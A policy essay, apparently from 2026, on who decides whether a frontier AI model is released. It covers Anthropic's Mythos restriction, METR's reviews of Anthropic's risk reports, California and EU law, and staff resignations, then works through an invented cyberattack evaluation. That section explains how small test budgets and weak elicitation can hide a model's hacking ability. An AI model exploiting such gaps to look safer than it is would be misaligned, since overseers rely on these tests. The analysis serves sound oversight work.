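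Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on how much the model helped find flaws in practice. These findings support much of Anthropic's case, since a model that quickly turns known flaws into working attacks is dangerous to anyone who is slow to install updates. But they also suggest that some of the alarm about undiscovered flaws went beyond the public evidence.

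The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not hacking. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the company's August report still left cyber risks out of its core threat models. For its most conspicuous refusal to release a model, the restriction of Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on its general freedom to hold back any model rather than on any of these thresholds. It had spelled out that freedom in a revision of the policy that same month.

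The lack of a threshold mattered more when it came to lifting the restriction. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). New safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 still had the hacking ability, so the case for release depended on how well those safeguards worked. Anthropic's policy had no published standard for how well they had to work, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a two-month delay was too short or too long.

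Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the delay among the safety decisions that had been very costly to the company. He was replying to criticism of Anthropic's record from Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue when it has seen a dangerous capability for itself, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it merely could not rule one out.

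### What outside reviewers disputed

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, has published the most detailed disagreements with a developer's reasoning. It began in October 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text (METR, 2026).

METR made its sharpest criticism in May, of Anthropic's February Risk Report. The report had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, drawing on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted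 one missing response as a "no". The report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's original report if it had relied on that report alone. It agreed because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported, even after Anthropic had proposed changes. Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had not shown it, and a company that reasons in the same way about a more capable model could easily be wrong.

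The next dispute was about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. Under the policy, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. In July Anthropic had also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

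Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR saw that version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

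Those last few hundredths mattered because once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that it has heavily redacted. Outside review is mostly optional below the threshold, though the Trust may demand one. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic then settled the matter itself, telling investors on 10 November, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

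Acting on a forecast is a sensible way to treat a hazard nobody has yet observed, because measurements confirm an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and readers have to take METR's word that its conclusions follow from what was redacted.

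The reviewers have depended on the company in other ways. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but readers could not have known about a review that Anthropic had vetoed. METR's review of the research threshold also appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date the Risk Report covered and four days before the date on Mythos 5.2's safety documentation, so it could influence the next decision but not the ones it examined.

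Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun to work with "embedded" evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and he wants a law that requires them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer who works with four companies can more easily risk displeasing one of them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, but they mostly publish test results and seldom judge whether a company was right to go ahead.

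### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, though developers don't have to involve any. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a release.

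Companies have a reason to promise little in their frameworks, because the law makes them follow what they write. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its scaling policy, and OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May 2026 to match its practices to legal requirements. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance document contains no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, since Calvin is objecting to that flexibility.

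The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets out one way to comply. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and may proceed with a model only if it meets that level. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified.

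In both places the developer still makes the first decision, but in Europe a public body can overrule it, probably only after the model is on sale.

The laws also treat worried employees differently. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response. An engineer who sees a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that has never happened might struggle to argue that the danger is specific, and engineers outside those roles might not be covered at all.

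Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. But it too concerns breaches of law, so an employee who thinks a lawful release is reckless has much less protection under either system.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report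 Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave the most informative response from the company's staff. He personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged that current models posed little risk. His fear was similar to Coxon's, yet he had chosen to stay. They seem to have disagreed less about the facts than about whether a responsible person should go on building such systems.

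Anthropic's formal complaints procedure is designed for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report these, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic must investigate, protect those who report from retaliation and give the board quarterly updates. But an employee who thinks the policy itself is reckless has no breach to report if the company is following it. The employee can comment on a draft Risk Report, but the chief executive can approve the report despite the objection.

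The resignations are only modest evidence that staff distrusted these procedures. The public accounts don't establish whether either man had used one, and two departures from companies with thousands of employees would mean little by themselves. Robinson's resignation is stronger evidence because he had worked on the documents meant to explain OpenAI's safety decisions. OpenAI replied by describing its controls in general and did not say what had happened to any objections he raised.

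Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, drew a stronger conclusion on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging the staff who care most about safety to leave. If many do, the companies will lose some of the people most likely to find fault with a draft risk assessment, whom Anthropic's and OpenAI's procedures both rely on. Staying also has a drawback if the companies can point to worried employees as a sign that somebody is keeping watch.

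Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board cover reports of suspected breaches, including those the company did not substantiate. If Anthropic published how many reports it received and how often they changed a decision, outsiders could judge whether staff use the procedure and whether it does any good.

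## Applying the biosafety rules to a decision on releasing an AI model

Staff who want to stop a release at an AI company depend mostly on rules the company wrote. Biology has several other rules for settling such a dispute, and they are easiest to compare when each is applied to the same facts.

This case is invented. A company's evaluators want to know whether its new model could take over a well-defended corporate network without human help. They build 12 simulated networks and let the model attack each one five times, with a budget of 2 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Of the 60 attempts, 30 complete the first of the attack's four stages, 12 the second, three the third and none the fourth.

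The development team says that nobody has shown a hazard, and it wants to release the model as planned in two weeks. The evaluators first want a better test, with 300 attempts, each on a different network and with a budget of 50 million tokens. They expect it to take four weeks, which would delay the release by about two. Four weeks is normal, since the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The delay would be a greater burden than the cost of the attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests with the same token budget, and its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of around $10 per attempt, so 300 would cost about $3,000.

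### What the clean trials rule out

If 60 attempts produce no complete success, the 3/n rule puts the success rate below about 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 attempts, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly calculates that a tester needs 299 trials without a success to rule out a 1 per cent rate with a 5 per cent chance of error.

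These are rates for a single attempt, and attackers can try again. At a success rate of 4.9 per cent, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 1 per cent, the chance would be 18 per cent.

The calculation also treats the 60 attempts as independent, although they used only 12 networks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that each task has its own probability of success, and that an average pass rate doesn't show how much those probabilities vary. Suppose the model either always or never beats a given network. Five attempts on that network then provide no more information than one, and failing on all 12 networks is compatible with being able to beat 22 per cent of all such networks. Even with 300 attempts, 25 on each of the 12 networks, the limit would still be 22 per cent.

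Weak prompting, poor tools and small budgets loosen the limit further. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. If the same factor of six applied here, which is only a guess, the limit after 60 attempts would be about 29 per cent.

| Assumption about the test | Limit after 60 clean attempts | Limit after 300 |
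|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent and conditions are realistic | 4.9 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| The same 12 networks, each one always or never beaten | 22 per cent of networks | 22 per cent of networks |
| Real attackers succeed six times as often as the testers | 29 per cent | 6 per cent |
| The budget is too small for anyone to finish | None | None |

The situation in the last row can happen in practice. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete one simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Thousands of failed attempts with 2 million tokens would have been no evidence that the models couldn't do it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) is right that a claim about what a model can do describes only a test set-up unless it explains how the testers drew out the ability.

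Better testers may therefore help more than extra trials. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would succeed against a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and against a safe one 10 per cent of the time. A single failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A tester using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 of them to get equally strong evidence on whether a model's harm rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000.

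Some dangers would require a much lower limit, such as one success in 100,000 attempts. To establish that, the evaluators would need about 300,000 attempts with no successes, which would cost $3 million at $10 each. A large company could pay, but it would also need enough different networks for the attempts to count as independent. Kaur uses 100,000 roughly independent trials as a practical ceiling, and thinks developers should rely on other kinds of evidence when the harm is too rare for such a test.

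### What the near misses add

Only three attempts reached the last stage, and all three failed. At 95 per cent confidence, the success rate at that stage could be as high as 63 per cent.

How much this matters depends on whether an attacker has to start over after a failed attempt. Suppose the true success rate at the last stage is 20 per cent. A fresh attempt reaches that stage one time in 20, so it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and an attacker who starts from scratch each time needs about 100 attempts on average. An attacker who can keep a foothold in the network after the third stage needs only about 25, 20 to reach the last stage and 5 to complete it. Defenders might notice him and throw him out, but the evaluators didn't test whether they would.

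*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether a model keeps its progress after a failure. In its example, a task has four stages, and testers start the model at the beginning of each stage ten times. It fails every time. The testers want to be 97.5 per cent confident that the chance of completing the whole task is no more than 1 per cent. Their results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the model back to the start, but for only ten if the model keeps its progress.

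The evaluators could apply this method by starting the model just after the third stage and testing the last stage directly. They also have some reason to expect the model to succeed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on a simulated 32-step corporate network attack rose as models got more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. The near misses make the mechanism plausible without proving that the model is dangerous, and plausibility is roughly what Sachs asks of an objector before the burden of proof moves to the other side.

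### The case under five rules

**If the evaluators must prove danger,** the company releases the model on day 14. The development team is correct that nobody has shown a complete attack, which is enough under this rule. NSABB's test in March 2012 favoured release in the same way. The evaluators could still prove danger by starting the new test at once. If the model's true success rate under the new conditions were 1 per cent, the 150 attempts they could finish in two weeks would have a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99^150). But they would need computing time and access to the model, and the development team would benefit if they didn't get them.

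**If the developers must prove safety,** the company first needs a limit. Suppose it decided a year ago that developers must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model succeeds in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. The first 60 attempts are too few to show that, so the company can't release the model on day 14. By day 28, the model would just meet the standard if it had made 300 attempts without a single success. This rule can hold back an acceptable model. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of making 300 attempts without a success.

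The developers could instead argue that their safeguards will stop attackers from using the ability. They would make this argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) stresses that a safety case has to explain why its evidence gives enough assurance, as well as present that evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that developers should name the decision the case supports and the changes that would invalidate the case. Here, one such change would be letting customers buy larger token budgets than the evaluators tested.

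An outside review of up to 30 days that began at once would end by day 30. The reviewers would have the results of the new test for two days before they had to decide. If the test ran a week late, the results would miss the deadline, and the outcome would depend on what happens when the time runs out.

**A limited release with a stopping condition** would let the company sell hosted access to, say, 200 vetted customers on day 14 while the test continued. Any complete success, in the test or in the customers' logs, would suspend access. This trigger is clearer than the tenfold growth limit on EcoHealth's viruses, because a model either takes over the network or doesn't. But a clean record among the customers would prove very little, because vetted customers rarely attack anybody and even a dangerous model would probably look harmless in their hands. The company would gain some revenue and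 defenders some time, but the evidence would still have to come from the test.

**An appeal that can't turn a refusal into an approval** requires a committee with the power to refuse. Suppose the company's committee has that power and refuses the release on day 10. The development team appeals to the chief executive, who may send the case back to the committee but may not release the model. If the committee sees the same 60 attempts, it will probably refuse again.

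| Rule | Day 14 | After day 28, if all 300 attempts fail | After day 28, if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators must prove danger | Full release | The model stays on sale | The company restricts it, if it still can |
| Developers must prove safety | No release | Full release | No release without adequate safeguards |
| Outside review of 30 days | No release | Release on day 30 | Delay or restriction |
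| Limited release with a stopping condition | 200 customers | Wider release | Access stops |
| One-way appeal after a refusal | No release | The committee votes again and probably approves | The refusal stands |

If the new test gives a clear answer, most of these rules lead to the same decision within a month. The choice of rule then mainly determines who is exposed to the model during the two weeks before the answer is known. That could matter a great deal if the model is dangerous, but the choice still matters much less than it does in biology, where there may never be an answer.

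The outcomes differ for longer if the test result is unclear. Suppose one of the 300 attempts succeeds, but the development team blames a fault in the simulated network. The model stays on sale during the argument if the evaluators must prove danger, and stays off sale if the developers must prove safety. Under the limited release, the company must decide beforehand whether a disputed success counts. The outside review also needs a rule for disputed results, because setting a deadline doesn't determine which side wins when the deadline passes.

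### Published proposals for review and appeal

Two prominent proposals for a 30-day review would settle that last question in opposite ways. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, proposes a US standards body for the most capable models, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by the industry. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which the body would regulate. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. In the invented case, a model with an unclear result wouldn't have passed, so the developer would bear the burden of proof.

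In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a maximum review period with "a default to release at expiration". The burden would then be on the government, which could restrict a model for longer only by invoking a specific legal power and stating its reasons. Her proposal lets reviewers order a bounded delay to collect more evidence, which would suit a test that ran a week late. The period should start only when reviewers have full access to the model, or a developer could use it up by handing the model over slowly.

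De Mooy was responding to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The government finalized its framework for these tests in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. De Mooy points out that nobody had publicly defined when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens at the end. In the invented case, these defaults would be harder to settle than the choice of institution, which a Council on Foreign Relations assessment described as "never the hard part".

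De Mooy also proposes the fullest right of appeal. A developer would receive a written explanation of the evidence, reasoning and standard behind a restriction, with only narrow security redactions, and would be told what it must do to have the restriction lifted. It could also appeal to a different authority. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly wants any restriction of a model to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. Hassabis's essay does not mention appeals.

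These appeals would help a developer with a good case more than one-way appeals would, because a new authority could reverse the decision. But De Mooy gives the right to appeal only to developers. A hospital that feared attacks could read annual statistics on the reviews but couldn't challenge a release. The invented evaluators couldn't challenge one either, although they know the model better than almost anyone.

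### How far the comparison holds

People have been drawing lessons for AI from biological oversight for some years. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposed such a committee, with institutional biosafety committees as one point of reference. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, looked to the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. They thought AI would be hard to regulate because governments have little expertise in it and its risks are hard to forecast. They added that some risks may arise during training. A decision about release comes too late for those, and in the invented case the company's own staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

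*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing biological research that uses AI before it begins and reviewing it throughout. This approach suits AI models well, because they can become more capable after release when someone adds tools or computing power.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models seem to dominate work on AI governance, particularly on catastrophic risks. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts the nuclear comparison for the possible consequences but not for how the technology spreads, since nuclear weapons need rare materials, while released AI models are easy to copy. Hassabis writes that human-level AI "cannot be compared to standard technological breakthroughs", although he models his standards body on the regulation of stockbrokers.

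The most useful difference from biology is that many of an AI model's dangerous capabilities can be tested safely. Nobody could expose people to Fouchier's virus to see whether it spread, but evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network 300 times without harming anyone. They can also try to repeat a disputed result on an exact copy of the model. An AI developer therefore has a weaker excuse for leaving a dispute about capability unresolved, and it is more reasonable to make the developer pay for the test. Testing helps less with biological weapons, because safe tests like the one on Claude Opus 4 stop at a written plan. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the public studies of AI and biological risk as exploring "theoretical threat models", so developers could say then, as the invented team does now, that nobody had shown a hazard.

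Some models are also easier to withdraw than any published paper or escaped virus. If the company keeps the model on its own computers, it can cut off every customer in an afternoon. The European Commission's chapter lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model among the steps a developer may have to take. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anybody can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. Releasing the weights on day 14 would therefore make the result on day 28 almost useless. A company could reasonably put the burden of proof on the evaluators for a small hosted release and on the developers for publishing the weights.

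Hosting a model also makes it practical to give access only to approved people, because an AI company already has accounts, logs and a way to cut off customers. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview this way. No US agency would arrange similar restricted access for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

But switching a model off can itself do harm. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in the summer of 2026, under a US export control order. Customers discovered without warning that the government could turn off a supplier they depended on. Withdrawing a model also can't undo an attack that has already happened. A stopping condition is therefore safer with 200 customers than with 200 million, because fewer people can misuse the model and fewer will suffer when it stops.

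Biology also has the problem of a shared employer, since most members of a university's biosafety committee may work for the university. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) applies lessons from this record to rules on biological data that could make AI models dangerous. It recommends a neutral arbiter who is neither hostile to scientists nor one of their funders, and criticizes earlier systems for delegating oversight to self-regulating committees. In the invented case, the evaluators and developers share a chief executive and probably own shares whose value depends on the launch, which would give them more personal money at stake than a university's biologists usually have.

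Delay also costs more in AI, and the company pays for it while other people benefit. Suppose each day of delay costs the company $2 million, so waiting from day 14 to day 28 costs $28 million. Suppose also that the model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, two weeks of open access would lead to attacks costing other people $500 million. Waiting prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so by the rule p × C < B the company should wait. But the company does better financially by releasing the model on day 14, unless it would have to pay for the damage.

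De Mooy also notes that dangerous abilities increasingly come from several models working together and sharing tools, while existing rules review one model at a time. Biology doesn't help with this problem. The invented model might be unable to do a dangerous task alone but able to do it with other models. Evaluators can test some combinations, but customers will assemble others that nobody tested.

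### Whether strictness helps careless rivals

One objection to putting the burden on developers is that careful companies would lose customers to careless ones, leaving the world less safe. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its unconditional promise in February 2026. The objection depends on how many attackers would switch models.

Suppose the same group of attackers would carry out ten serious attacks a year with the careful company's model under a lax rule, five under a strict rule, and 30 with a careless rival's model. If the strict rule drives a share x of them to the rival, the total is 5(1 − x) + 30x, which is more than ten only if x is above 20 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that a strict rule can reduce the total number of attacks even if it drives a few attackers to a more dangerous model.

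If the rival's model is equally capable and easier to misuse, attackers who choose carefully are probably using it already. The strict rule then prevents few attacks, but it also drives few people to the rival. The rule does the most good when the careful company is ahead, because nobody else yet offers the same ability. A company with a two-month lead can wait two weeks and still be first. The objection becomes much stronger if the developers can never meet the standard, since a rival will then catch up and release its model anyway.

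A rule that covers every leading developer would answer most of the objection. Hassabis's proposed rule would apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights are public, and exempt less capable ones. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and propose bodies that could limit access to systems they considered too dangerous. Rivals who agree on this much have less reason to fear being the only one to stop. A US rule still couldn't prevent an attacker abroad from downloading a foreign model, so it would protect Americans less than its wording might suggest.

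A common rule can also give some companies an unfair advantage if only they have read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, complains that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the White House framework. A small developer that doesn't know the standard can't prepare for it, however careful it is. Publishing the thresholds would fix much of this problem, and the government could still keep the test questions secret.

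### Whether internal procedures survive commercial pressure

The opposite objection is that no internal procedure can restrain a company when enough money depends on the launch. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that Hassabis has described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worries about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories. Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which is the kind of change critics expect. Its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public is evidence against the objection, but executives made both decisions and could have made either one differently.

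The objection is strongest against procedures that leave everything to the judgment of people under pressure. In the invented case, the company could have set the 1 per cent limit, the number of attempts and the token budget before it chose a release date. The development team would then have had to argue openly for changing the standard, which is harder than arguing that an unclear result is good enough. The company could also have given the committee's refusal the same force as a university biosafety committee's, so that the chief executive couldn't reverse it.

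Biology offers only modest support for that last idea, because nobody knows how often those committees refuse anything important. A chief executive who can't overrule a committee might still choose agreeable members or let them know what decision she hopes for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests a partial remedy, having auditors check release decisions, escalation and the controls on overriding them. Auditors could notice, for example, that the committee had approved every model on the planned date. Their findings would be more convincing if they reported to the board and the company couldn't easily dismiss them.

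Outside reviewers can also give in to pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. De Mooy adds that the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. An official who wants American companies to beat their foreign competitors may press for a quick approval, as a sales director would, and one who is angry with a company may press for a refusal.

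It would therefore be safer to require approval from two bodies that answer to different people. In the invented case, the company's committee and an outside reviewer would both have to approve a full release. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to approve a dangerous model, both would give in only 4 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher if the same pressure reached both. Two bodies would also refuse more safe models than one body would. For a small hosted release that the company can withdraw, one approval might be enough.
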